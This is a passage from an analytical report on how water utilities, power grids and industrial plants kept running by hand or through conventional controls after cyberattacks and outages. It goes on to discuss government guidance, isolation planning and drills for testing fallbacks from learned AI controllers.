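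A week later the plant was still off the internet, and the two people in the public works department were running it "manually instead of remotely", according to *Cyberattacks in Minnesota expose vulnerability of U.S. water systems* (University of Minnesota Water Resources Center, 2026). The automatic equipment inside the plant was probably controlling most of the process again, and someone had to be there to change its settings, which would be conventional control without the remote connection. The two employees can't have adjusted every pump and valve themselves, because covering all 168 hours of the week would have required each of them to work 84.

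Staff already ran one part of the plant by hand before the attack. They could change the chemical dosing rates only from inside the building, so the attackers could stop the water but not change how it was treated.

### Plymouth without its communications

Plymouth, a Minneapolis suburb of about 80,000 people, lost contact with 14 lift stations at about 12:30 a.m. on 27 July. These stations raise wastewater so that it can keep flowing through the sewers. Two water towers also stopped sending pressure readings. Michael Thompson, the city's public works director, says in CCX Media's *One Week Later* (2026) that the city disconnected everything from the internet and "just went to a full manual operation".

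Thompson described that operation differently to MPR News, saying crews "had to physically go out to lift stations or the water towers" to make sure they were running properly. The crews seem to have mainly checked equipment. Local controls at many of the stations may have kept the pumps going, with people replacing only the lost communications. The City of Plymouth's *Communications restored at Plymouth water facilities* (2026) supports this reading, since it says the problem affected only equipment connected through the mobile phone network. However, ASIS International refers to compromised PLCs at all 16 sites, so some stations may have needed more help than others.

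The city restored the connections on Tuesday afternoon, after about a day and a half. Water levels and quality stayed normal throughout. The sewers were the more urgent problem, because when a lift station stops pumping, the pipes behind it fill until wastewater backs up into basements. If a crew spends 15 minutes on each station, including the drive, it needs three and a half hours to visit all 14, so the city would need four crews to visit every station once an hour. Thompson called the response "all hands on deck". The city was lucky that the attack came at night, when households produce little wastewater.

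### A town that had failed two weeks earlier

Maple Plain, west of Plymouth, also lost some automated functions on 27 July. It declared a local emergency that day, watched the system around the clock and ended the emergency two days later. Drinking-water service never stopped, according to the City of Maple Plain's *Cyber Security Incident-Update 07-29-26* (2026).

The same town had suffered more harm on 11 July without an attack, when it lost water pressure and told everyone to boil their water. The City of Maple Plain's *July 11, 2026 Water Incident After Action Report* (2026) attributes the incident to a failed radio link between the water tower and the treatment plant, and to disabled alarms for this kind of failure.

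The most likely explanation is that staff knew about the second failure. The town had also just tested its alarms, backup controls and communication links because of the July accident, so that accident may have helped prepare staff for the attack. The two failures weren't identical, and the attack may have disabled less. But the comparison is better than most, because the town, the plant and probably most of the staff were the same.

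### Boil-water notices and longer manual operation

Other places did worse, including Clayton County, near Atlanta, where several pump stations failed in the middle of the night. *Georgia water systems were hacked. Were minicomputers the way in?* (Kann and Yamanouchi, 2026) reports that parts of the county temporarily lost water and that officials issued a brief boil-water notice. The county first treated this as an ordinary outage, and investigators suspected an attack only later, according to WSB-TV's *Water supply under attack by cybercriminals* (2026).

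The delay shows the risk of a fallback plan that depends on knowing the cause of a failure. Operators at a stopped pump station see the same thing whether a motor has burnt out or an intruder has changed a password, and they have to restore pressure before they know which happened. If they restart the pump through a PLC that an attacker still controls, it may stop again.

A state spokesperson says in Michigan Public's *FBI investigates as Michigan joins Minnesota in reporting cyberattacks* (2026) that attackers also affected nine systems in Michigan, but that all of them kept operating safely and local operators dealt with the problems. Nationally, however, the attacks had "led to boil water notices and forced utilities into sustained manual operations", according to an email from Alec Davison quoted in The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Several states report cyberattacks as spy agencies suspect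 Iran is targeting water* (2026). Davison is an analyst at WaterISAC, an organisation through which water utilities share security information. Neither Davison nor the federal alert names the utilities or gives the number of days they ran by hand, so the longest periods of manual work have the least published detail.

### Ransomware on the server above

Ransomware, which encrypts files so that attackers can demand payment, usually hits servers rather than PLCs. On 14 March 2026, staff at the water treatment plant in Minot, North Dakota, a city of about 50,000, found a ransom note on a server's screen. They unplugged the server and worked by hand for about 16 hours. The best evidence is a letter from the city and an internal document, which The Record's *North Dakota water treatment plant reports March ransomware attack* and Minot Daily News' *City water treatment plant targeted by ransomware*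 (2026) describe.

As part of the manual work, staff frequently checked gauges around the site. The city says they kept the water safe and maintained the right pressure in every storage facility. Nothing in the published accounts suggests that the attackers reached the PLCs. If they didn't, the staff had mainly lost their usual means of monitoring the plant, and could get the same information more slowly by walking round it. A plant whose learned controller runs on a server would be in much the same position if only that server failed and the PLCs could hold the process without it.

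Ransomware hit the main server of the water plant in Arkansas City, Kansas, in September 2024. Backup systems and manual controls kept the water running, but the plant needed round-the-clock staffing, overtime, and help from retired and outside operators, according to Cowley Post's *City details efforts to fully recover from cyber attack*. The city put the cost of new equipment, software and technical support at $105,201 and the cost of investigators, lawyers and communication with the attackers at $58,550. Insurance was due to cover most of these costs.

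### Breakers, presses and wind farms

On 23 December 2015, intruders took over control-room computers at three regional electricity companies in Ukraine and opened breakers at dozens of substations, cutting power to about 225,000 customers. In a 2016 analysis for the SANS Institute, a security training organisation, and the US electricity industry's information-sharing centre, Lee, Assante and Conway describe how the attackers also ruined the devices that carried commands to the substations, so dispatchers could no longer close the breakers from the control room. Crews drove out and closed them by hand, and power returned within several hours. Two months later, the companies had still not restored all of their automation.

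Norsk Hydro, a Norwegian aluminium producer with about 35,000 employees, lost servers and office computers across its plants to ransomware on 19 March 2019. Its smelters kept producing with more manual work. The division that presses aluminium into window frames, tubes and other shapes fell to about half its normal output in the first days, because its plants could not connect to their production systems. After a week, most of the division had recovered to 70–80% of normal output, but one unit was still nearly stopped. The company estimated the first week's cost at 300 to 350 million kroner. The BBC reported that retired workers came back to some plants to help run them the old way.

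A cyberattack on Poland on 29 December 2025 hit at least 30 wind and solar farms, a manufacturing company and a plant that supplies heat to almost half a million customers. According to CERT Polska, the national team that responds to computer attacks, the intruders damaged controllers that linked the farms to the grid operator. The operator could no longer monitor or control the farms remotely, but they kept generating electricity. At the heat plant, security software blocked a program meant to destroy data, so the plant did not have to use its manual procedures.

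| Case | What attackers disabled | How the site kept going | How long | Output and damage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Braham | Controls of the well and treatment plant | Stored water, then hand control of the pump, a restored backup or both | Up to 2 hours after discovery, then at least a week of on-site operation | Water from the tower only, no physical damage |
| Plymouth | Links to 14 lift stations and two towers | Crews visited the sites | About a day and a half | Normal service, no reported damage |
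| Minot | One server | Staff read gauges on site | About 16 hours | Normal service, one infected server |
| Ukraine | Control-room computers and links to substations | Crews closed breakers by hand | Several hours without power, at least two months with reduced automation | 225,000 customers cut off, ruined communication devices |
| Norsk Hydro | Servers and office computers | Employees did more work by hand, with some retired workers | Weeks | About half of normal output in one division at first, high costs |
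| Poland, wind and solar farms | Controllers linking farms to the grid operator | The farms' own automatic controls | Until repair | Normal generation, damaged controllers |

"Manual operation" covers very different work in these cases. The Ukrainian crews operated the equipment by hand, while most of the reported work in Plymouth and Minot was checking. In Poland, the turbines and solar panels needed no one to run them. Only part of this record is therefore evidence that people can control a process by hand, and the rest is better evidence that conventional controllers can keep working when all the systems above them fail.

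### What the successes had in common

Storage is the clearest advantage water utilities have over electricity companies. A water tower keeps the taps running after the pumps stop because the weight of the water maintains the pressure without any computer. Power cables hold no such reserve, so the Ukrainian customers lost power as soon as the breakers opened, before crews could reach the sites.

The manual tasks were also simple, such as starting a pump, closing a breaker or reading a gauge. A breaker stays where the crew leaves it. Crews had to know where to go and which switch was safe to use, but the tasks otherwise required little of the skill that fades without practice. They were much easier than adjusting the two interacting valves at ENEOS every 15 minutes. Norsk Hydro had the most complicated manual work, and it lost a great deal of output.

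Equipment that can work locally also helped, but only if it responds appropriately when it loses contact. On 13 July 2025, the computer that controls the water tower in Golden Valley, another suburb of Minneapolis, stopped communicating because of a technical fault. Valves in the system then closed automatically and cut parts of it off from each other, according to FOX 9's *Twin Cities boil water advisory caused by technical failure, low pressure*. Golden Valley and two neighbouring cities lost pressure. The lost signal would have done less harm if the valves had stayed open.

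Recovery there was slow because the cities had to raise the water pressure gradually. Refilling empty pipes too quickly can break them, as the Golden Valley city manager explains in Star Tribune's *'Perfect storm' led to Twin Cities suburban boil water advisory*. Starting a fallback ten minutes late can therefore delay recovery by a day. Residents of the three cities had to boil their water until the following afternoon.

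Each plant had enough people nearby to run it by hand. Braham managed with a staff of two because the plant is small and the repair took only a couple of hours. Arkansas City and Norsk Hydro needed far more labour than usual, and both got some of it from retired workers, who had run those plants with less automation. This reserve will shrink, because after ten or fifteen years with a learned controller, many of the most recent retirees will have spent their last working years supervising it. They may then be out of practice, like the current staff.

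Staff also knew that something was wrong and could find out the true state of the plant. Maple Plain's radio failure shows what happens when staff lack that information, as does an earlier outage in Blaine, Minnesota. Blaine's workers could run the water system by hand, but the software that should have warned them about a low water tower wasn't working, and they didn't know to start until the tower was empty. WCCO's *City Officials Still Investigating Blaine Water Outage* reports that residents began calling about their taps just after 8 a.m., and within about 20 minutes officials learned that the whole city was without water. Workers needed about an hour to bring in extra wells and connections to neighbouring cities.

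### When attackers change the PLC's program

The attackers of July 2026 mostly made themselves obvious. When a screen goes blank at 12:30 a.m., crews go out to look. An attacker who leaves the screen working can do more damage because crews have less reason to check.

Four days before the Minnesota attacks, US agencies updated *Iranian-Affiliated Cyber Actors Exploit Programmable Logic Controllers Across US Critical Infrastructure* (2026), an advisory from the FBI, CISA and other agencies. It describes intruders who copied the program from a PLC, changed it and loaded it back. At one American site, the changed program still ran the equipment, but added instructions overrode those that kept the process within safe limits. The agencies also found that intruders had altered the data on operators' screens and disabled shutdown and alarm logic. "Operators see normal displays. No alerts fire,"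 said Kurt Gaudette of the industrial security company Dragos, as quoted by The Philadelphia Inquirer.

The agencies attribute those changes to a group linked to Iran, which they had not officially tied to the July attacks. The July attackers may have made similar changes in at least one place. The FBI and EPA mention an organisation that found unexplained differences in its PLC programs at several sites.

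After such an attack, a plant with a learned controller can't rely on conventional control as its first fallback. Suppose Braham had used a learned controller to decide when the well should run, with the PLC starting and stopping the pump. When the pump stopped, an operator might reasonably have blamed the learned controller, as the newest and least familiar program, and switched it off. The pump would have stayed off because the fault was in the PLC. If the attackers had changed the PLC's logic and left the screens normal, switching off the learned controller would have appeared to work, because the display would have shown conventional control holding a normal level while the tower emptied.

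Remote manual control also runs through the PLC, so operators would have to use the switch at the pump. On some equipment the switch's "hand" position connects power directly to the motor, but on other equipment it only sends a signal to the PLC, which may not start the motor. An electrician needs to check in advance which kind a plant has, and can do so by switching the PLC off during maintenance and trying to start the pump.

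If attackers have altered a PLC's program, returning to conventional control means restoring a clean copy. The FBI and EPA warn utilities to make sure that the backup doesn't contain the attackers' changes. An intruder may have been in the system for months, and nightly backups will have copied the altered program. It is safer to restore a copy that engineers approved and stored offline when they last made a planned change to the plant. The copy has to match the current equipment, so engineers should save a new one after every planned change.

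Small utilities often depend on contractors for this work, and many share the same one. The FBI and EPA note that similar network setups supplied by outside companies may have let the attackers succeed against one customer after another. Sharing a contractor could also slow repairs. If a contractor with six technicians looks after 30 towns and each town's PLC takes half a day to restore, the last town waits two and a half working days, even if the technicians take no days off. A supplier of learned controllers would have the same problem after an attack on its cloud service, because all its customers would need help at once.

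### The towns that nobody has named

Five of the affected Minnesota cities have been publicly identified: Braham, Plymouth, Maple Plain, South St. Paul and, according to Security Today's *Minnesota Water Facilities Shift to Manual Operations Following Cyberattacks* (2026), St. Cloud. The state classifies the identities of the others as nonpublic, so no published record shows what staff did at more than 25 systems. Most information about the five comes from city officials, who naturally emphasise that the water stayed safe.

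The state's count also can't be used to calculate a success rate for manual operation. Minnesota's technology agency counted a system as affected if investigators confirmed malicious activity in its equipment, whether or not water service suffered. Some of the 30 systems may never have needed manual operation. If only ten had to switch to manual control and two of those failed, the failure rate would be 20%, but dividing by all 30 would put it below 7%.

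The records probably omit few large outages, because a utility that loses pressure has to warn its residents, and a boil-water notice for a whole town is hard to keep secret. They could easily omit near misses, such as a lift station that crews reached minutes before it overflowed, or a week of double shifts that left the staff exhausted. Near misses would be the most useful cases for anyone planning a fallback, because they show how much margin was left.

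The public cases are also biased toward processes that are easy to run by hand. The attackers looked for PLCs exposed to the internet, which are common at small utilities with simple pumps and few staff. Large chemical plants and refineries rarely appear in the record, either because they are better protected or because their operators don't publish incidents.

### A faster plant with less in reserve

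A learned controller could remove some of Braham's advantages without changing any of its equipment. Suppose it saved money by letting the tower fall to a fifth of its capacity before refilling it when electricity was cheap. At the lowest point, the two-day supply would shrink to 9.6 hours. If the well stopped then, at 12:30 a.m., average consumption would empty the tower by about 10 a.m., an hour before the restart assumed earlier. The town would lose pressure and have to boil its water, even if its two employees made the same repair.

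A fast process gives operators even less time to act, and none of the cases above shows people keeping a fast, unstable process steady by hand. The Ukrainian crews came closest in industry, but their local networks were connected to a national grid that was still running. Power stations elsewhere kept the frequency steady automatically while the crews closed breakers one by one.

Interactions between units would make manual operation harder still. Plymouth's crews could treat each lift station separately, because a wrong decision at one has little effect on most of the others. In a plant where a learned controller coordinates steam, cooling and several columns, a change on one unit disturbs the next, and operators at local switches would have to coordinate by radio. They might have to run each unit well below its usual load to leave room for mistakes. Norsk Hydro's lost output gives a rough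 idea of how much production could fall, although its plants had lost production data more than control.

The Polish wind farms are a better model for a fast plant than Braham. They kept running because the automatic controls that held each machine steady were local and did not need the equipment the attackers destroyed. A fast plant needs similar fallback loops, with their own sensors and a program that nobody can change over the network. If engineers can't provide them, the plant should be able to shut down safely without its PLCs, and the people who depend on its product need a stock that lasts until it restarts.

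## What authorities ask for and how readiness can be tested

Governments have begun to ask companies to prepare fallbacks before an attack. In December 2025, nine agencies from seven countries published guidance on AI in industrial plants. CI Fortify, an international programme that reached the US in May 2026, prepares critical infrastructure to run in isolation during a cyberattack, whatever software a plant uses. Both leave companies to work out how to show that a fallback works.

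### The December 2025 guidance

CISA and the other eight agencies want every process that uses AI to have a way back to traditional automation or manual control. Companies should decide in advance how poor the AI's results may become before a non-AI system takes over. Their safety procedures and incident plans should also explain how to bypass or replace the AI.

Authorities advise buyers to ask whether a product can run on the premises or without a constant connection to the supplier's cloud. They also advise buyers to agree with the supplier on when AI features can go on or off, and to keep the switch under the operator's control. Such a contract does not settle whether managers let the night shift use that switch. The operators at Yokkaichi worked for the company that owned the plant, but they still phoned a colleague to ask whether they could stop the controller.

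The agencies warn that staff who rely heavily on AI may lose the manual skills they need when it fails. They recommend written procedures and training in checking the AI against other evidence, such as voltage readings, a separate temperature sensor or the operator's own senses. That would help a crew decide when to disable a controller, but it wouldn't teach them to run the plant afterwards. The guidance gives no schedule for refresher training in manual control.

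The agencies recommend that logs record the AI's actions under its own identity, separate from that of any person or machine. After an attack, engineers could then list every setpoint and gain they have to check.

None of this includes a number that a fallback has to meet. The guidance gives targets of 25% less downtime and 15% lower maintenance costs in a fictional business case for AI that predicts generator failures, but none for how long a plant may take to return to conventional control or for its output afterwards. The agencies could have asked each company to set and test its own target, since no single figure would suit both a water tower and a microgrid. International standards don't fill the gap, because the agencies find that current ones for AI are mostly written for office systems. The guidance is also voluntary, according to its disclaimer.

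### CI Fortify and the order of isolation

In CI Fortify, CISA tells operators to assume that during a conflict telephone lines, the internet and suppliers will be unreliable, and attackers will already have some access to the plant's network. Cybersecurity Dive reports that operators should therefore be able to isolate their vital systems and keep running safely "for weeks to months". They should also practise switching to manual control in case isolation fails and attackers disable the equipment. Crowell & Moring's *CISA's "CI Fortify" Initiative Signals New Expectations for Critical Infrastructure Resilience* (2026), a law firm's summary, adds that this practice should include drills because written plans are not enough.

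The Australian Cyber Security Centre (2026) published an international guide to isolation on 28 July, the day after the attacks on Minnesota's water systems. Under the guide, companies first identify their vital systems and their most important customers, such as military bases, and set a target for how much power or water those customers must receive. They then map every connection to the vital systems, build points where they can cut those connections, and write a plan for cutting them in stages, each with a trigger defined in advance.

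The guide illustrates this with a fictitious electricity transmission company. The table's left column lists the example's five stages, and the right column gives the probable effect on a learned controller, which the guide does not discuss.

| Stage | Probable effect on a learned controller |
|---|---|
| 1. Remote workers lose access to OT | It keeps running, but the supplier's engineers may be unable to log in |
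| 2. Staff on the premises lose remote access to OT | Engineers have to go to the equipment to adjust it |
| 3. The company cuts all links between OT and other networks | A controller in the cloud or on an office server stops |
| 4. It cuts less important links to other OT networks | A controller inside OT may lose readings from other sites |
| 5. It isolates the vital systems completely | Only a controller with everything it needs inside the isolated network keeps running |

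At stage 3 the defenders themselves switch off a cloud-hosted controller, possibly before any attacker has touched it. If they cut the link while the controller is still running units, the watchdogs on all those units will trigger the fallback at about the same time. Withdrawing the controller at stage 2 is better, because it still works then and the crew can take over one unit at a time. The isolation plan therefore needs a separate trigger for withdrawing the learned controller, earlier than the one for cutting the link.

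A cloud-hosted controller also gives managers a reason to delay isolation. If it saves €1,000 a day, two months of isolation cost €60,000 in lost savings alone, and the warning that prompted it may prove false. Managers will find it easier to isolate early if they have already accepted that cost.

Like the guidance on AI, CI Fortify is not binding, but Crowell & Moring expect it to matter because regulators, insurers and courts may use it as a baseline after an incident. Greig (2026), in *Cyber experts call on CISA to create mandatory federal OT rules*, reports that an industry coalition has asked for compulsory standards only for equipment that federal agencies own. Outside checks will probably remain rare, so most companies will have to test themselves. CISA began pilot assessments of companies' readiness in May, but according to Cybersecurity Dive, layoffs and retirements had reduced staff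 at the regional offices that were to support the work. Alger (2026), in *CISA Cuts Critical Infrastructure Security Resources*, reports that CISA will also roll back some of its services for critical infrastructure.

### Cloud, on-site and embedded controllers

The Australian guide lists private clouds among the outside connections that a company has to map, so moving a controller to one does not protect it from isolation. Cloud control also conflicts with the network design that CISA and its partners prefer, in which data leaves the plant but outside systems have no lasting access to the plant. That design suits a program that only watches for faults, but a cloud-hosted controller has to send commands back. With a one-way link, the controller could still calculate setpoints and show them on an office computer. If the setpoints changed slowly enough, operators could type them in, as the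 crew at ENEOS did for six months.

A controller on a server inside the plant can keep running when the plant is isolated if everything it depends on is inside too. The Australian guide lists services that plants often share with their offices, including logins, time signals, data storage and virtual servers. Crowell & Moring also suggest looking for dependencies on licence servers. Software that checks its licence once a month could pass a two-hour isolation test and still stop in the fourth week of a real attack.

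Even if an on-site controller keeps running during isolation, operators may not want to keep using it. Isolation blocks new instructions from outside but does not undo changes an intruder has already made, and CISA tells operators to assume that attackers have some access. The controller will also receive no updates or help from its supplier while isolated. Over several months, the weather, raw materials or customer demand may drift from the conditions it was trained on, so operators need a threshold for withdrawing it during isolation too.

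CISA and its partners warn that some devices with built-in AI may need an internet connection to function. This may include embedded controllers, which run inside a PLC or another device, even though they seem the most independent of a network. Switching off the AI may also mean switching off the whole device, including the fallback loop. An engineer can test for both problems on a workbench before installation by unplugging the network cable, disabling the AI feature and checking whether the ordinary control functions still work.

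An on-site server within the OT network is usually the best of the three options for a plant that expects to isolate itself. It can keep working without outside links, and operators can switch it off without losing the PLC that has to take over.

### When a supplier has to withdraw a service

A legal order can end a service as abruptly as an equipment failure. On 12 June 2026, the US government applied export controls to Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which the AI company Anthropic had released three days earlier. The order barred foreign nationals from using the models, inside or outside the United States. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the order took effect immediately and the company had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and access returned the next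 day, 19 days after the suspension.

These were general-purpose models, not plant controllers. The case is relevant only because it shows how little notice customers may get and how an order aimed at some customers can affect all of them. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* describes the order as a secret letter issued without warning. The government has since developed a framework for access to advanced models, but Conner (2026) notes in *The Many Open Questions* that it had not been published, so it was unclear which models it covered.

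A notice period in a contract is little help against an order that takes effect immediately. Storing the model on the plant's own server would keep it running, but an order might also forbid its use or maintenance. The safest approach is to treat a legal withdrawal as another kind of isolation. A plant that can run for weeks without outside services can also manage 19 days without one supplier, and in a legal withdrawal its operators can still trust their screens and sensors.

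### Drills that cut the power

US military bases regularly practise for a similar loss in *black start exercises*, in which a base disconnects from the commercial grid and runs on its own generators (islanded operation). By law, each military department must hold at least five of these exercises a year until fiscal year 2032, according to the U.S. Army's *USACE Black Start Exercise Brings Light to Readiness*. This requirement is much stricter than anything the agencies ask of plants that use AI.

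Fort Knox, in Kentucky, started preparing for power outages after a 2009 ice storm left it without electricity for 10 days. In October 2018, its local grid started the generators automatically when staff cut the supply. A year later, staff shut off all six substations, and the base ran on its generators for two hours. Less than a month later, circuit failures caused two real outages in the northeast of the base within two days, according to the U.S. Army's *Cutting the Cord to Test Energy Resilience*.

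Other bases found problems. In *JB McGuire-Dix-Lakehurst Pulls the Plug*, Stapleton (2020) reports that generators started at some buildings but not at others at a joint base in New Jersey in November 2020. Where no generator starts, it may have failed or may never have been installed, and both are useful to discover. The U.S. Army's *Black Start tests Fort Carson resiliency* reports that an exercise in Colorado immediately exposed discrepancies in grid components and power storage. At Fort Stewart, Georgia, generators were running within a minute of the power cut in April 2026, but a crew had to get one of them back online, according to the U.S. Army's *Fort Stewart-Hunter Army Airfield goes dark for Black Start* (2026).

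Robert McMahon, then the Pentagon official in charge of the programme, told Congress that the most important lesson was how poorly leaders had understood the gap between "what we thought was going to happen versus what actually occurred", Air & Space Forces Magazine reports. A tabletop discussion would not have revealed that gap, because participants would have relied on the same mistaken expectations.

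The most disruptive exercise took place at Fort Bragg, North Carolina, in April 2019. The Army cut power to the base, which had over 50,000 soldiers, for more than 12 hours without warning to see realistic reactions, according to Army Times' *Here's the story behind that massive Fort Bragg power outage* (2019). It apologised the next day for the alarm. Army Times' *Fort Bragg apologizes for faux power outage* (2019) reports that the cut spared the base hospital, but the Associated Press (2019) found that the hospital still worked at reduced capacity and had to reschedule appointments.

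These exercises are better evidence about equipment than about people. They show whether a generator starts, but no one has to balance a generator by hand as operators balanced the two valves at Yokkaichi. The accounts also come from the bases themselves and are mostly favourable. The Fort Stewart test lasted eight hours, about 2% of a two-week isolation. A participant in an exercise at Joint Base Langley-Eustis in Virginia, quoted in DVIDS's *Powering Through the Dark*, said a longer one would have had a significant effect on daily life and raised many questions. The practice of actually disconnecting the supply is worth copying.

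### A switch-off test

A plant can test its fallback in the same way by disabling the learned controller. The test should vary three conditions: whether the crew knows it is coming, whether the network is available, and whether the crew can trust the displays. Changing one at a time makes it easier to see what caused a poor result.

| Trial | Notice to the crew | Network | Displays | What it reveals |
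|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, two hours | Announced | Connected | Trusted | Quality of the transfer and of the fallback's control |
| B, two hours | Announced | Disconnected | Trusted | Hidden dependencies on outside services |
| C, two hours | Announced | Connected | Screens covered | Whether staff can run the plant from local gauges |
| D, two hours | Unannounced | Connected | Trusted | Time to notice, decide and take over |
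| E, several days | Announced | Disconnected | Trusted | Whether people and supplies last |
| F, on a simulator | Unannounced | Disconnected | False readings | Whether the crew can recognise an attack |

In one trial, an operator uses the normal off switch. In another, an engineer unplugs the link, so the watchdog has to detect the loss. The Australian Cyber Security Centre recommends isolating all vital systems together, since testing only some of them may miss dependencies. A cautious company can begin with one unit, but the test is complete only when all of them have been isolated together. Fort Stewart's sister airfield also started small, with a two-hour rehearsal before the full exercise, according to EIS Council's *Why the World's Leading Organizations Run Black Start Exercises*.

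Trial C covers the screens instead of falsifying them, because false readings in a running plant could cause a real accident. A supervisor in another room can still see the readings and can stop the trial. In trial D, the supervisor, the people responsible for safety, and anyone outside the plant who might be harmed know the date. The crew knows only that the trial will happen that month.

Trial D has to measure the crew's decisions as well as their skill, because a crew that can run a plant well by hand may still take too long to decide to switch to manual control. *Water sector passes, government sector fails* (Starks, 2026) describes a CISA exercise in which testers broke into a water facility and a government organisation. The water facility quickly detected and isolated them, but the government organisation did not act on the security alerts it received.

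Each trial should produce five measurements:

- *Transfer disturbance* is the largest jump in an actuator command at the switch, together with the largest deviation from target that follows.
- *Time to stable operation* runs from the loss of the controller until the readings have stayed within their normal range for, say, half an hour.
- *Output kept* is what the plant still delivers, compared with the target for its most important customers as well as with normal production.
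- *Staff needed* includes colleagues who came in to help and experts who advised by telephone.
- *Endurance* is how long the plant could continue before it ran out of people, chemicals, fuel or storage.

The time budget provides the missing pass mark. Suppose that in trial D the crew of the nearly full water tank notices the failure after 15 minutes, decides what to do after another 12 and has the level loop running 18 minutes later. Takeover has then taken 45 minutes, and the tank overflows after 48. The crew succeeds, but the 3-minute margin is too small to allow for a slower response on a bad night. If the company requires takeover within half the time budget, the crew fails. More practice might help. Engineers could also change the learned controller's limits so that it leaves 7.5 m³ of free space instead of 4. At a surplus of 5 m³ an hour, that would give a budget of 90 minutes, and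 the same performance would pass.

Staff numbers from a short trial also allow a first estimate of how long a plant can sustain manual operation. If manual operation takes four people at all times, it requires 672 working hours a week. A plant with 12 qualified operators could cover that only if each worked 56 hours a week and nobody was ill or on leave. They might manage for two weeks, but not for the months that CI Fortify asks companies to plan for. At 40 hours each, the plant would need 17 operators. Trial E then shows problems that this estimate leaves out, such as tired people making mistakes or a delivery that depends on an office computer.

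A single pass is weak evidence of reliability. Even ten straight successes are compatible, at the 95% confidence level, with a fallback that fails 26% of the time. Takeover times are more informative than the number of passes. If one crew's takeover slows from 20 minutes to 30 over a year, managers can act before the crew fails a test.

### The danger to production

Plant managers can reasonably object that such trials put production at risk to prepare for an event that may never happen. A badly tuned loop may spoil a batch, or an operator may open the wrong valve. At Fort Bragg, the disruption also spread to people who had no part in the test.

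The direct cost of testing is often modest. Air & Space Forces Magazine reports that the early black start exercises cost $250,000 to $500,000 each, but those covered entire bases. If a learned controller saves a plant €300,000 a year, running without it for four full days a year loses about €3,300 of those savings. Four extra people around the clock at €50 an hour add €19,200, so labour is most of the expense.

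If each of the four trial days carries a 1 in 1,000 chance of a €2 million accident, the expected loss adds €8,000, for a total of about €30,500 a year. If a failed fallback would also cost €2 million, the trials pay for themselves when they reduce the yearly chance of such a failure by more than about 1.5 percentage points. A plant that relies on operators who have never run it by hand would probably gain that much, while one with a reliable, frequently used conventional loop may not and can test less often.

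Managers can also lower the risk of the trial by choosing a quiet day, leaving spare capacity in tanks, keeping the safety system active and stationing an engineer at the controls. The supervisor needs a rule for stopping, such as ending the trial when a reading is halfway between its normal range and its alarm limit. In trials A and D, the learned controller is usually still available, so the supervisor can restore it if the engineers have already tested the switch back. Managers would have none of these advantages in an attack. *No power, no problem* (Nagan, 2026) describes a similarly limited exercise at a US base in South Korea. The exercise cut power only to selected facilities, but some staff still had to relocate to continue their work.

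The objection is strongest for fast or dangerous processes, where a mistake could injure someone before the supervisor reacts. Plants that run them should not practise manual control on live equipment. They can put the conventional loops in charge of one unit at a time, test the safe shutdown when maintenance requires one anyway, and practise the rest on a simulator. If the managers of an ordinary, slow plant consider even a two-hour announced trial too dangerous, they should not list manual control as a fallback in the emergency plan.
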